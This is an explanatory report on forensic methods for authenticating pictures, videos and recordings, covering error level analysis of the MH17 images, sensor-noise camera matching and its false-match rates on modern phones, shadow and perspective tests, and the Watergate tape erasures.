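The following year Dill, Lewis and colleagues (2016) examined the pictures with Tungstène, a professional suite of forensic tools. They found differences in compression and noise in the same parts of the cloud picture and judged both pictures too heavily manipulated to have any credibility as evidence. They were more confident about the left-hand cloud, which Bellingcat had excused. In the other picture the launchers differed from the field around them, but Dill and colleagues could not tell whether someone had pasted them in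 or only sharpened them. The ministry had said it blurred the field to hide the satellite's resolution, and blurring the ground but not the vehicles might well produce some of these differences. Krawetz was scathing about this report too, and is quoted calling it "outright fraud" in *'Fraud' Alleged in NYT's MH-17 Report* (Parry, 2016), an article that sides with the critics.

The evidence about the dates was much better. Bellingcat compared vegetation, marks in the soil and a growing pool of fluid under a vehicle with dated pictures on Google Earth, and concluded that the ministry's picture of the base came from the first half or middle of June. It then bought commercial satellite imagery of 17 July. Bellingcat (2015) calculated that the satellite had captured the new picture of the base within 36 minutes of the time printed on the ministry's version, whichever of two time zones the ministry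 had used. According to the campaign site Promote Ukraine, a prosecutor at the later trial in the Netherlands said that the ministry had not supplied the originals and that investigators had also concluded that Russia manipulated the dates. Bellingcat was therefore probably right that the dates were false, but this does not support its use of error level analysis.

### Files from generative models

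A fully generated picture may contain no splice, because the model produces the whole image and a program saves it once. In that case, there is no point in looking for an area with a different compression history. When AI is used to edit a picture, whether this search works depends on the tool. Some tools replace only the selected area, which may leave a detectable difference between it and the surrounding pixels. Others regenerate the entire picture, including parts that look unchanged, which gives all of it the same recent history.

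The metadata may be more helpful. Several popular programs for running image models on a home computer store the prompt and settings in the picture file by default. Some commercial services add a standard label that identifies the picture as AI-generated, and since September 2025 China has required providers to put such a label in the metadata. A label or prompt is good evidence if nobody had a reason to add it falsely, but someone who wants to discredit a genuine picture can add one in seconds.

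Removing these traces is just as easy. A screenshot creates a new file without them, and many platforms strip them on upload. A free program such as ExifTool can also copy the camera model, date and location from a real photograph into a generated one. Making the rest of the file consistent with the copied metadata is harder, because the forger also has to match the compression tables, the thumbnail, the order of the blocks and the camera's usual picture size. Many forgers don't bother or don't know they should, so it is still worth checking for contradictions, even though a consistent file proves little.

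### An old iPhone in a California case

In *Mendones v. Cushman and Wakefield* (2025), a California court found that two videos of a supposed witness, Geri Haas, were deepfakes and dismissed the case. The court relied mainly on what it could see and hear, including looping footage, a monotone voice and a clear difference from a real video of Haas. The metadata became important when the plaintiff, Maridol Mendones, tried to explain the videos.

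Mendones declared that AI had been used in the videos and blamed Haas for supplying them. According to the metadata, one of the videos was captured with the rear camera of an iPhone 6 Plus running iOS 12.5.5. Berman, writing for the legal technology organization EDRM, quotes the court's objection that Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, requires iOS 18 and at least an iPhone 15 Pro. The court found Mendones's explanation unbelievable.

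The court's conclusion about the videos looks right, but this argument is weaker than it seems. An iPhone 6 Plus can't run Apple Intelligence, but its owner can send a video to an online AI service, and someone with a computer can generate a video and write any phone's name into the file. The court suspected that somebody had added metadata to the exhibits later, partly because they contained a copyright notice, which is unusual in a phone recording. The metadata does contradict any claim that the file is both an untouched recording from that phone and a product of AI.

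Berman compares the case with *Rossbach v. Montefiore*, where the contradiction was harder to explain. The plaintiff said that a harassing message had appeared on her iPhone 5, but a defence expert showed that the phone's operating system could not have displayed the emoji in the message. If the picture of the message really showed her phone's screen, neither a website nor a later conversion could account for the emoji.

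An examiner could have tested the *Mendones* video in a similar way. The iPhone 6 Plus records at no more than 1080p and does not use HEVC, a compression format Apple introduced for recording on later models, so a 4K or HEVC file could not have come straight from its built-in camera app. If the video passed those checks, the examiner would next record a few clips on an iPhone 6 Plus with iOS 12.5.5 and compare the files block by block.

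## Matching a picture or video to a camera by its sensor noise

A file's structure can suggest that it came from an iPhone 6 Plus, but not which one. To link a picture to an individual device, examiners use the sensor fingerprint, called photo-response non-uniformity (PRNU).

### Where the fingerprint comes from

A camera's sensor has millions of pixels, and small manufacturing flaws make some of them slightly more sensitive to light than others. A pixel that is 1% too sensitive records 101 where an average pixel would record 100, and 202 where it would record 200. The pattern stays the same for the life of the sensor, and two sensors of the same type have different patterns. Examiners describe a recorded picture as

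*I* = *I*₀ + *I*₀*K* + *N*

where *I* is the recorded picture, *I*₀ is the ideal picture that a perfect sensor would have recorded, *K* is the fingerprint and *N* is all other noise. Each letter stands for a grid with one number per pixel. For the pixel that is 1% too sensitive, *K* is 0.01.

The fingerprint's strength is proportional to the light reaching the sensor, so very dark areas contain almost no fingerprint. It also disappears in areas so bright that every pixel records the maximum value.

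### From reference pictures to a score

Suppose an examiner has Ben's phone and a disputed photograph. The examiner takes a few dozen reference pictures with the phone, preferably of something bright and plain such as a clear sky. A program smooths each picture to remove its noise and subtracts the smooth version from the original. The difference, called the residual (*W*), contains the fingerprint, other noise and some leftover detail from the scene. For each pixel, the program then combines the *n* reference pictures:

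estimated *K* = (*W*₁*I*₁ + … + *Wₙ**Iₙ*) / (*I*₁² + … + *Iₙ*²)

The estimate of a pixel's sensitivity error is the slope of the straight line through zero that best fits its residuals plotted against its brightness. Random noise tends to cancel out over many pictures, and bright pictures count for more because the fingerprint is stronger in them. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 100, 200 and 50 in three pictures, with residuals of 1.5, 1.8 and 0.1. The estimate is (150 + 360 + 5) / (10,000 + 40,000 + 2,500), or 0.0098, so the pixel is about 1% too sensitive. Programs usually also subtract the average of each row and column, which removes some patterns shared by all cameras of a model.

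To test the disputed photograph, the program computes its residual. It also multiplies the estimated fingerprint by the photograph's brightness, which gives the noise that the photograph should contain if it came from Ben's phone. It measures the correlation between the two grids, then slides one over the other and measures again at every position. If the phone took the photograph, there should be one sharp peak where the grids line up. The peak-to-correlation energy (PCE) measures how sharp it is:

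PCE = (correlation at the peak)² / (average squared correlation away from the peak)

The usual threshold for declaring a match is a score of 60. The formula squares both the peak and the typical correlation elsewhere, so at that score the peak is between seven and eight times as high as the typical correlation.

The PCE also depends on the number of pixels in the picture. For unrelated grids of *n* pixels, the average squared correlation is about 1/*n*, so the PCE is roughly *n* times the squared correlation at the peak. A correlation of 0.01 gives a PCE of 1,200 in a 12-megapixel photograph, but 30 in a crop of 300,000 pixels. Cropping can therefore turn a clear match into a miss, even if the remaining pixels are unchanged.

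### The 2009 test

*Large scale test of sensor fingerprint camera identification* (Goljan, Fridrich and Filler, 2009) tested the method on more than a million pictures from 6,896 cameras of 150 models. At a threshold of 60, 2.4 in 100,000 comparisons with the wrong camera scored as a match (the false match rate), and 2.38% of comparisons with the right camera did not (the missed match rate). The other 97.62% of right-camera comparisons matched. Dividing 97.62% by 0.0024% gives a likelihood ratio of about 40,000, meaning that a match is about 40,000 times as likely if the picture came from the tested camera as if it came from some other camera.

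The chance of a false match is therefore 0.000024 for each comparison with a camera that did not take the picture. If the police compare the picture with the fingerprints of 10,000 such cameras, they should expect 10,000 × 0.000024 = 0.24 false matches. The chance of at least one is about 21% if the errors are independent.

The reliability of a match from such a search depends on the base rate, which is the chance that the right camera is in the database. If that chance is 10%, each search will produce on average about 0.1 correct matches and 0.24 false ones, so only about 29% of matches will be right. The same score is much more convincing when the police had already seized a particular phone for other reasons and compared the picture only with that phone.

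Forensic experts and police came to regard false matches as rare accidents. Sensor-noise evidence had reached a US federal court by 2011.

### False matches between phones

The 2009 error rates do not apply to modern phones, which process a picture heavily before saving it. Iuliani, Fontani and Piva (2020), in *A leak in PRNU based source identification. Questioning fingerprint uniqueness*, collected more than 33,000 pictures from Flickr, taken with 372 phones and 114 cameras. They made a fingerprint for each device from 20 to 35 pictures, then compared it with other pictures from the same owner and with pictures other owners took on the same model.

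| Device | False match rate at a threshold of 60 |
|---|---|
| iPhone 11 | 0.1% |
| iPhone 11 Pro | 8.5% |
| Samsung Galaxy S9 | 0% |
| Samsung Galaxy S10 (12 megapixels) | 18.1% |
| Huawei P20 Pro | 28.6% |
| Huawei Mate 20 Pro (20 megapixels) | 27.4% |
| Huawei Mate 20 Pro (40 megapixels) | 0% |
| Fujifilm X-T30 camera | 99.2% |

Some of these rates are based on few devices (the P20 Pro pictures came from only two owners), but two checks support the main finding. Two Flickr accounts might belong to one person with one phone, so Iuliani and colleagues checked the location data of some matching pictures and found that they were taken in distant places. For the Fujifilm model, the serial numbers stored in the files confirmed that the pictures came from different cameras.

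Raising the threshold does not solve the problem, because on the affected models, pictures from the wrong device often scored well above the median for pictures from the right one. A threshold high enough to exclude the false matches would also exclude many true ones.

These rates apply only to devices of the same model, which are the hardest to tell apart. The false match rate between a Samsung phone and a Canon camera may still be tiny. But if the metadata has already established the model, the only serious alternative is that the file came from another Galaxy S10. In that case, a score above 60 has a likelihood ratio of at most 1/0.181, or about 5.5, even if the right phone always matches, so an examiner who quoted 40,000 would overstate the evidence several thousandfold.

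### What phone software adds to the noise

In the iPhone 11 Pro, the cause is portrait mode. The phone blurs the background to imitate an expensive lens, which removes much of the natural noise, and then adds artificial noise so that the background doesn't look too smooth next to the face. Vázquez-Padín, Pérez-González and Pérez-Miguélez (2025), in *Apple's Synthetic Defocus Noise Pattern*, showed that phones of the same model with the same version of iOS add the same pattern, and that this pattern can be stronger than the sensor's fingerprint. They wrote software that finds the affected areas and ignores them. When they retested pictures from the three iPhone owners whose photos had falsely matched, a threshold of 160 produced one missed match and no false matches. They chose 160 using those same pictures, so the software may do less well on others. An examiner who has the original file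 can more simply switch off the portrait effect in Apple's Photos app and recover the unblurred picture.

Samsung phones have a different problem, a repeating diagonal pattern that *Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images* (Vázquez-Padín, Pérez-González and Martín-Del-Río, 2025) reports in pictures from the global versions of the Galaxy S9, S9+, S10 and S10+. Most comparisons between these phones scored above 60, even when the models differed. The American versions don't have this pattern, so it can't explain the 18.1% in the table, which comes from American phones. Similar patterns occur in the cheaper Galaxy A53 to A56, and the A56 only came out in 2025.

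Raw files don't contain the diagonal pattern because they bypass the Samsung processing that creates it. Using raw reference pictures from one S10, the researchers found 94% of the true matches and got no false ones at a threshold of 60. The figure was held down by HDR, a mode in which the phone merges several exposures and shifts parts of them by a few pixels to align them. Taking raw reference pictures requires the phone itself, and the A-series models the researchers studied can't save raw files.

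Phones from 2025 are harder still to match. Loison, Bammey and colleagues (2026), in *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones?*, tested 30 of them, comparing only phones of the same model and software version and leaving out zoomed pictures. The usual threshold of 60 did not separate right phones from wrong ones, so they raised it for each group until only 5% of the wrong comparisons passed, and counted how many true matches remained. They then repeated the test after correcting each score by subtracting the average score that the same picture got against the other phones in the group.

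| Phone | Threshold for 5% false matches | True matches found, ordinary score | True matches found, corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 10 Pro | 2,652 | 50.8% | 60.0% |
| Galaxy S25 Ultra (largest group) | 1,117 | 30.0% | 44.0% |
| iPhone 17 Pro Max, iOS 26.1 | 1,527 | 11.2% | 93.8% |
| iPhone 17 Pro Max, iOS 26.2 | 314 | 13.8% | 90.0% |

(The thresholds are for the ordinary score. The corrected score needs much lower ones.)

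The improvement on the iPhones suggests that the fingerprint survives the processing that all the phones share. But a false match rate of 5% is about 2,000 times the rate in the 2009 test. No group had more than six phones, which is too few to measure a much lower rate. Loison and colleagues say that the correction is not ready for casework.

The correction also works better in this experiment than it would in many real cases, because the right phone was always in the group. Suppose a picture scores 500 against the phone that took it and 220, 200 and 180 against three others. Subtracting the average of the other phones' scores gives the right phone 500 − 200 = 300. The phone that scored 220 gets 220 − 293 = −73, mainly because the average subtracted from it includes the right phone's 500. If the police never seized the right phone, that phone gets 220 − 190 = 30 and looks like a weak match.

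If the disputed photograph scores 900 against Ben's phone, an examiner can still obtain five more phones of that model with the same software and compare the photograph with each phone's fingerprint. Scores of 20 to 40 on those phones would make the match to Ben's phone fairly convincing, though five phones are too few to establish a low error rate. Scores of 600 to 850 would suggest that most of the 900 comes from processing the phones share.

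A fingerprint match also does not show that detail the phone's own AI filled in is accurate. *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (2026) gives the example of characters on a number plate too small for the lens to resolve.

### Video and stabilization

Phones steady a shaky video by shifting, rotating and sometimes bending each frame, so the fingerprint lands in a slightly different place in each one. A rotation of one degree moves the edge of a frame 1,920 pixels wide by about 17 pixels. If a program averages these frames, the fingerprint blurs instead of getting stronger.

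The program can try different shifts, rotations and sizes until the fingerprint lines up, but every attempt is another chance of an accidental match. If each attempt had a false match rate of 0.0024%, a thousand independent attempts would have about a 2.4% chance of producing at least one false match.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Video capturing device identification through block-based PRNU matching*, reduced the searching by cutting each frame into six strips and taking the best match among them. They didn't try any rotations, since a slight rotation hardly moves the pixels near its centre. With a single frame from each video, this gave an AUC of 0.91. Searching with whole frames gave 0.85 with rotations of up to one degree, and 0.72 with rotations of up to two. An AUC of 0.91 still means that the wrong device gets the higher score in about one random pair out of eleven. Results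 were better with nine frames, and in the test with the most camera movement, the method then linked every video to the right device with no false matches.

But the six devices were an iPhone 4S, two each of the iPhone 5c and iPhone 6, and an iPad Mini. None of these models is newer than 2014, and stabilization has become more aggressive since then, so the results are weak evidence about video from a current phone. An examiner can start with the first frame, which stabilization usually does not alter.

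### What a match or a miss shows about AI

An AI-generated picture does not come from a camera sensor, so in principle it should not match any camera. *Boon or Bane* (Klier and Baier, 2026) compared 150 AI-generated pictures with the fingerprints of 22 phones. At the usual threshold of 60, every picture from ChatGPT 5 falsely matched every phone, and the false match rate for Adobe's Firefly Image 4 was 61%. An examiner who relied on that threshold could have attributed an AI-generated picture to a suspect's phone.

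The false matches came from an anomaly in the corner of the generated pictures. When Klier and Baier kept only the central 512 by 512 pixels, the false match rate fell to zero for both generators. They caution that they had few pictures and that the phones were old. Cropping should also weaken genuine matches. It keeps about one forty-sixth of a 12-megapixel photograph, so by the rough formula above, a genuine match that scored 1,200 would fall to about 26. Klier and Baier confirmed that generated pictures still matched their own generator's fingerprint after cropping, but did not report whether photographs still matched their phones. Trimming only a narrow border might weaken genuine matches less, but that would need testing.

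If a picture strongly matches one phone but not others of the same model, that supports the claim that this phone's camera took it. The match does not show that the scene was real, because the phone may have photographed a screen. Someone can also copy a camera's fingerprint into another picture. *Sensor Noise Camera Identification* (Goljan, Fridrich and Chen) and *Evaluating the Robustness of PRNU Source-Camera Attribution to the Fingerprint-Copy Attack* (Geradts, 2026) offer tests for this, but a high score is still strong rather than conclusive evidence of origin.

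Examiners can also look for a part of a picture where the fingerprint is missing. If someone uses AI to replace a shop sign in a genuine photograph, the rest may still match the phone while the sign does not. This works only for fairly large areas. With a correlation of 0.01, even a genuine sign measuring 100 by 100 pixels would score about 1, the average for unrelated noise. Reaching 60 would take about 600,000 pixels. A dark area or the blurred background of a portrait may also lack the fingerprint, even in a picture nobody has tampered with.

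A picture that matches no camera was not necessarily made by AI. The photographer may have used another phone, or another lens on the same phone, since each lens usually has its own sensor and therefore its own fingerprint. Cropping, HDR, portrait mode or a platform's recompression may have weakened the signal.

A failure to match a camera can be very weak evidence that a picture is AI-generated. In the 2026 figures, the ordinary score missed 88.8% of true matches on the iPhone 17 Pro Max with iOS 26.1. Even if a generated picture were certain to fail to match, the likelihood ratio in favour of AI over that phone would be only 1/0.888, or about 1.13. With the 2009 miss rate of 2.38%, the ratio would be about 42. But a picture from any other camera would be almost as certain to fail, so the result would still not distinguish AI from an ordinary photograph taken on a different device.

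## Checking the scene by eye and by measurement

A platform copy may have lost its metadata and most of its sensor noise, but it still shows the scene. Anyone can judge the scene by eye, and an examiner can also measure it, because light and perspective follow rules that a forger may have broken.

### Judging by eye

Henry Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier asked 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, to classify 28 pictures, videos, sound clips and passages of text as authentic or AI-generated. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), the participants did slightly worse overall than random guessing would, and the difference was statistically significant.

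| Medium | Accuracy | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures | At chance | Accepting synthetic items as genuine |
| Sound | At chance | Accepting synthetic items as genuine |
| Video | Below chance | Dismissing genuine items as fabricated |
| Text | Below chance | Dismissing genuine items as fabricated |

Legal training gave no advantage. Participants were most confident about the medium they judged least accurately. Taking the test made them less confident, but the size of the drop had little to do with how badly they had done.

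A juror who made the same errors would tend to believe a cloned voice and doubt a genuine video, and that doubt would help anyone seeking a liar's dividend by claiming that real footage is fake. However, the results for each medium are less certain than one would expect from the number of participants. If the 28 items were split evenly, only seven were videos, and people may have scored below chance on them because those seven happened to contain misleading cues.

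The viewers in *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* did much better, but there were only 24 of them, and they had a different task, which was to judge whether a clip really showed a named person. Accuracy also depends heavily on the quality of the fakes. People can catch an extra finger, but many can only guess when a generator stops making such mistakes.

Experience may not help much in spotting a fake at a glance. PYMNTS's *Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities* (2026) summarizes a *New York Times* profile of Hany Farid published on 14 June 2026. It reports that Farid has begun to fail his own tests, and quotes him as saying "I feel like I'm going blind". But he also told a class at Berkeley that he remained confident in his abilities, though each investigation takes time. These statements are compatible if he doubts only his first impressions and still trusts his full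 investigations. His doubts may go further, because Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026) reports him saying that fakes now evade tools he created.

### Drawing lines through shadows

According to Longreads (2026), Farid came to rely on physics partly because of a forged photograph from the 2004 US presidential campaign that showed the candidate John Kerry beside the actress Jane Fonda.

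To test shadows, an examiner picks a recognizable point on a shadow, such as the tip of a lamp post's shadow, and draws a line from it through the matching point on the object, the top of the post. In the real scene that line leads to the light, because the top of the post blocks the light from reaching the tip of the shadow. A camera without lens distortion records straight lines as straight, so the line on the picture must also pass through the light's position, which may be outside the frame. If there is only one light, all lines drawn this way must meet at that point. Two lines nearly always cross somewhere, so the test needs at least three.

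Farid explains in *Photo Forensics* (2015) that the rule works for a nearby lamp as well as for the sun, and for shadows on walls as well as on the ground. In one example, he pasted a car into a street scene. The lines from the street's own shadows met at one point, but the lines from the car's shadow missed it. He also warns that when the light is behind the camera, the lines meet in the lower half of the picture or below it, which looks wrong but is normal.

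A simpler rule, that shadows cast by the sun should be parallel, is popular but unreliable. *How to Distinguish AI-Generated Images from Authentic Photographs* (2024) states this rule and lists the non-parallel shadows of someone's legs as an error in one picture. Vertical posts on level ground do cast parallel shadows, but in a photograph those shadows usually converge or spread apart, as railway tracks do. Legs are also often not parallel. Anyone who applied the rule strictly would reject many genuine photographs.

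### When the matching points are unclear

The shadow of a round treetop has no obvious tip, so an examiner often can't draw an exact line from the shadow through the treetop to the light. *Exposing Photo Manipulation with Inconsistent Shadows* (Kee, O'Brien and Farid, 2013) instead uses a wedge that starts at a point in the shadow and includes every part of the object that could have cast that point. The light must be somewhere in the wedge. Shading on the object itself, such as the dark side of a fold in a shirt, gives a looser limit because it shows only that the light is on one side of a line.

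The light has to satisfy all these limits at once. Suppose a lamp post, a tree and a man have shadow tips on the bottom edge of a print, at 0, 10 and 20 cm from the left. If *x* is the distance in centimetres from the left edge and *y* is the height above the bottom edge, the wedges might be:

| Shadow | Where the light can be |
|---|---|
| Lamp post | *x* at least 0, and *y* between *x* and 2*x* |
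| Tree | *x* at most 10, and *x* + *y* at least 10 |
| Man | *x* at least 20, and *y* at least *x* − 20 |

A light at *x* = 5 and *y* = 8 is consistent with the shadows of both the lamp post and the tree. No position is consistent with both the tree and the man, because *x* would have to be at most 10 for the tree and at least 20 for the man. The examiner must also consider a light behind the camera, which makes every wedge point the opposite way from its shadow tip. In that case *x* would have to be 0 or less for the lamp post and 10 or more for the tree, which is also impossible, so no single light could have cast all three shadows.

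Somebody may have added the tree rather than the man, because the man's shadow agrees with the lamp post's (a light at *x* = 20 and *y* = 30 fits both). The examiner would need more shadows from the scene to find out. Kee and colleagues wrote a program that checks for an overlap and, if there is none, looks for a small group of shadows that conflict.

They tested it on more than a million simulated composites, in which different lights lit different objects. The results depended on how many limits the program used and how far apart the lights were.

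| Limits used | Difference in light direction at which the program detected 80% of composites |
|---|---|
| 10 | 100° |
| 20 | 35° |
| 50 | 10° |

The program did not reject any of the simulated genuine scenes, but the simulation supplied correct limits. A person can connect a shadow to the wrong object. Kee and colleagues trained five people for an hour and gave them a test picture. All five completed the analysis, in 30 minutes on average, but one drew an invalid limit. A mistake like that on a genuine photograph could lead to a false accusation.

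Another examiner can at least look at the wedges and find the mistake, which is an advantage over a score from software trained to recognize fakes. In Scientific American's *A deepfake can ruin you before breakfast*, Farid says that when he testifies, he names the specific artifact he found and does not say that a picture is fake "because the computer told me so".

Some forgeries pass the shadow test. Kee and colleagues rotated an apple in one picture without changing its shadow, and the test missed this because the wedge was wide. It also missed a toy robot's shadow that they had distorted by moving its points along the lines leading to the true light. Examiners cannot use the method under a heavily overcast sky, and in a room with several lamps they must compare only areas that clearly share one light.

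### Perspective and reflections

Parallel edges in a scene, such as the top and bottom of a row of windows, also have to meet at one point in a photograph, called the vanishing point. Suppose a point is *X* metres to the right of the camera, *Y* metres above it and *Z* metres in front of it. Its position in the picture, measured from the centre, is

(*fX*/*Z*, *fY*/*Z*)

where *f* is the focal length expressed in pixels. Now follow an edge that moves *a* metres right and *b* metres up for every *c* metres away from the camera. The farther it goes, the less its starting point matters, and its position in the picture approaches (*fa*/*c*, *fb*/*c*). Every edge with the same direction therefore heads for the same point. If *f* is 1,000 pixels and a level wall runs 1 metre to the right for every 2 metres away, its horizontal edges should meet 500 pixels to the right of the centre. (Edges that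 get no farther from the camera stay parallel in the picture.)

An examiner extends the edges of a wall's windows, gutter and foundations until they meet, then does the same for a shop sign mounted flat on the wall. If the sign's edges clearly meet somewhere else, someone may have pasted it in. The examiner must first be sure the edges really are parallel, because old buildings sag and signs can hang crooked.

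The same rule applies to reflections. A line from any point to its reflection in a flat mirror is at right angles to the mirror, so all such lines are parallel in the scene and share a vanishing point in the picture. If a photograph shows a woman at a mirror, an examiner can draw lines from her nose, an earring and a shirt button to their reflections and check whether the three lines meet at a single point. *Exposing Photo Manipulation With Inconsistent Reflections*, by O'Brien and Farid, presents a forensic technique for finding such inconsistencies. The rule does not hold for reflections in curved glass or rippled water.

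### Errors from low resolution and lenses

Shadows and perspective survive compression and shrinking much better than sensor noise does, but the lines are less certain in a small picture. Suppose the tip of a shadow and the top of a post are 100 pixels apart, and the examiner can locate each to within 2 pixels. In the worst case, the errors are in opposite directions and the line is off by about 2.3°. If a platform has shrunk the picture so the points are only 20 pixels apart, the same 2-pixel errors can put the line off by about 11°. The examiner then has to widen the wedge, and wide wedges overlap easily, so forgeries are easier to miss in a poor copy. If the examiner draws thin lines instead, a genuine picture can look impossible.

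A wide-angle lens causes a different error by bending straight lines, especially near the edges of the frame, so lines that should meet may miss one another. An examiner can estimate the bend from something known to be straight, such as the edge of a modern building, and correct the picture before drawing lines. Kee and colleagues suggest widening the wedges instead. Some phones also reshape faces near the edge of a wide shot, and a panorama combines several viewpoints, so correcting for the lens alone may not be enough.

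### The Oswald backyard photograph

Lee Harvey Oswald was arrested for the assassination of President Kennedy in 1963. A photograph found among his belongings shows him in a Dallas backyard with a pistol, two left-wing newspapers and a rifle of the type used in the killing. Oswald told the police that someone had put his head on another person's body. His widow, Marina, said she had taken the picture.

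*The Oswald Backyard Photographs*, by the House Select Committee on Assassinations, reports that a British forensic photography expert and a Canadian defence analyst both thought the backyard pictures were fakes. The British expert had worked from copies. The committee's own panel, in the 1970s, insisted on original negatives and prints made directly from them. The camera had moved slightly between two of the pictures, so the panel could view them together in three dimensions, where a retouched object would appear at the wrong depth. It found no evidence of fakery. An FBI examiner had already matched a negative to Oswald's camera using irregularities along the negative's edge, a film-era counterpart of the sensor fingerprint.

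The shadows still looked wrong to many people, including Farid at first. *Is That Photo a Fake?* (Farid, 2013) explains that a line from the shadow under Oswald's nose seemed to point straight up, while a line from the shadow of his head to the top of his head pointed diagonally to the right. It is hard to tell which part of the nose cast which part of the shadow, so Farid built a three-dimensional model of Oswald's head and body. He adjusted it until he found an arrangement in which a single light, representing the sun, reproduced all the shadows in the photograph, including the long one under the nose.

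This refutes the claim that the shadows were impossible. Farid goes further and concludes that the picture is not a composite, though he accepts that someone could have staged it. That conclusion depends partly on how hard the forgery would have been. Live Science's *Incriminating Photo of Lee Harvey Oswald Not Faked* quotes him as calling it "highly improbable" that anyone could have made such a perfect forgery with 1963 technology. The argument is reasonable for a print that police held in 1963, but an examiner could not use it for a picture posted online today.

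Critics also said that Oswald was leaning too far to stay upright. Pittala, Whiting and Farid (2015), in *A 3-D Stability Analysis of Lee Harvey Oswald in the Backyard Photo*, tested this in four steps:

1. They posed a model of a man of Oswald's height, 1.75 metres, to match the photograph.
2. They divided his weight, which they took to be 64.4 kg, among 14 body parts using standard anatomical proportions, and added a 3.4 kg rifle and a 1 kg pistol.
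3. They calculated the overall centre of mass, which is the average position of all the parts weighted by their mass.
4. They checked whether the point on the ground directly below it was inside the area enclosed by his feet.

The point was well inside, so the pose was stable. Pittala and colleagues then moved each part's centre of mass by up to 10 cm in a random direction and repeated the calculation a million times. Only 0.01% of the results were unstable. That figure is not the probability that the real pose was unstable, because random shifts largely cancel out, whereas a model that leaned too far forward or back would have all its upper parts wrong in the same direction. Such an error is possible because one photograph gives limited information about depth. Still, the analysis shows that a stable pose fits the picture, which is enough to answer the critics. Even an unstable pose would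 not have proved fakery, since a camera can catch someone in mid-step.

### How well generated pictures obey the rules

Early image generators made frequent geometric errors. *Perspective (In)consistency of Paint by Text* (2022) tested OpenAI's DALL·E 2 with prompts such as three cubes on a sidewalk on a sunny day. The shadows often looked plausible, but lines drawn from them through the cubes did not meet at one point. The model had more trouble producing believable reflections, and even those that looked reasonable were geometrically inconsistent when measured.

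The following year, Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*, collected generated pictures that had fooled simple software designed to detect pixel-level traces. Software that analysed only geometry, including shadows and perspective, could still identify them reliably. The researchers concluded that the generators of the time could not reproduce the geometry of real pictures, though the paper's full title ends with "for now".

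Generated images still contained perspective errors in December 2025, when *ControlVP* (2025) introduced a method for correcting them. The user supplies the outlines of a building, and the software regenerates the picture so that its edges point towards consistent vanishing points. Such research often builds on older, openly available models, so it provides little evidence of how often the best commercial models make such errors. However, a forger who notices a perspective error can use this method to repair it.

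According to Kupferschmidt (2026), in *Deepfakes are everywhere. The godfather of digital forensics is fighting back*, Farid still examines shadows and reflections, but sophisticated fakes increasingly challenge the method. The results from 2022 and 2023 do not give an error rate for the image and video models in use at the end of 2026. An examiner who suspects that a street scene is synthetic could generate 100 similar scenes with several current models, mix them with 100 real photographs, and have a colleague mark the shadows without knowing which are which. If 10 generated scenes and one real one fail the shadow test, a failure still supports the suspicion, but the test misses 90% of fakes.

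Video gives the examiner more to measure. As a camera moves along a street, the vanishing points of each building have to move consistently with the camera's motion, and the shadows of parked cars should stay fixed on the ground. A model that produces one convincing frame may still fail to keep these details consistent over several seconds.

### Why an impossible scene counts for more

If an examiner has measured carefully and excluded a second light, lens distortion and mismatched points, an impossible scene is strong evidence that someone fabricated or altered the picture. A consistent scene is much weaker evidence that the picture is authentic. Take a composite with a 35° difference in lighting, which the simulated test with 20 limits detected 80% of the time, and suppose that the examiner's own mistakes make 1% of genuine photographs look impossible. (The 1% is only illustrative.)

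| Rival to a genuine photograph | Likelihood ratio if the shadows conflict | Likelihood ratio if the shadows agree |
|---|---|---|
| Composite with lights 35° apart | 80 in favour of the composite | About 5 in favour of a genuine photograph |
| Picture from a model whose shadows fail 10% of the time | 10 in favour of the model | 1.1 in favour of a genuine photograph |
| Real but staged scene | 1 | 1 |

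A genuine picture with a false date will also pass, but its shadows can sometimes contradict the date. A 2-metre post that casts a 2-metre shadow on level ground shows that the sun was 45° above the horizon. In London the sun rises only to about 15° on the shortest day of the year, so the picture can't have been taken there on that day.

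## Examining sound recordings and cloned voices

Examiners of sound recordings rely on the traces that the recording machine and the room leave in the sound, since a recording has no shadows or vanishing points to measure. Much of the method comes from the investigation of a single tape. On 20 June 1972, three days after the Watergate break-in, a hidden system recorded President Nixon discussing it with his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman. When the White House had the tape copied for a court in November 1973, 18½ minutes of the conversation turned out to be a loud buzz. In *Proposed Outline for Use in Questioning Richard Nixon*, a memo for the Watergate prosecutors, Denny (1975) points out that the buzz covers only the part about Watergate.

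### How the Watergate panel counted the erasures

Judge John Sirica asked six specialists in acoustics and sound recording to examine the tape. According to Time's *The Secretary and the Tapes Tangle*, the White House and the prosecutors had selected them together, so neither side could easily dismiss them as the other's hired witnesses.

They had the account of Nixon's secretary, Rose Mary Woods, to test. She testified that she was transcribing the tape on 1 October 1973 when the phone rang. She said she pressed "record" by mistake and must have kept her foot on the pedal that moved the tape. But she said the call lasted only about five minutes, and she denied causing the rest of the buzz.

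The panel received her recorder, a Uher 5000, and another Uher for comparison. In these machines the tape first passes an erase head, which removes the old signal, and then a record head, which writes a new one. Time's *A Telltale Tape Deepens Nixon's Dilemma* explains how the panel made the heads' traces visible by rubbing the tape with a fluid containing magnetic particles, which settled along the magnetized lines.

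When a Uher's erase head switches off, it leaves a mark of four fine lines on the tape. The head switches off only when someone presses one of the machine's keys. Lifting a foot off the pedal stops the tape but leaves the head on, so it makes no such mark. The panel found five four-line marks in the buzz, each paired with an earlier mark that the record head had made on starting. Somebody had therefore started and stopped the recording by hand at least five times.

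There were also four start marks without a matching stop mark. Nobody can start recording twice without stopping in between, so the experts thought that later erasures had probably wiped the missing stop marks. In their January 1974 report, they said there were at least five segments and perhaps as many as nine.

Other tests supported this. The tape had no splices and was the right length for its type. The buzz was a 60-hertz tone with as many as forty multiples of that frequency, the pattern typical of noise from American mains electricity. The panel reproduced the buzz on Woods's recorder, but could not after replacing a faulty rectifier, a part that converts alternating current to direct current. Three places that the erase head had missed each held a fragment of speech-like sound lasting less than a second.

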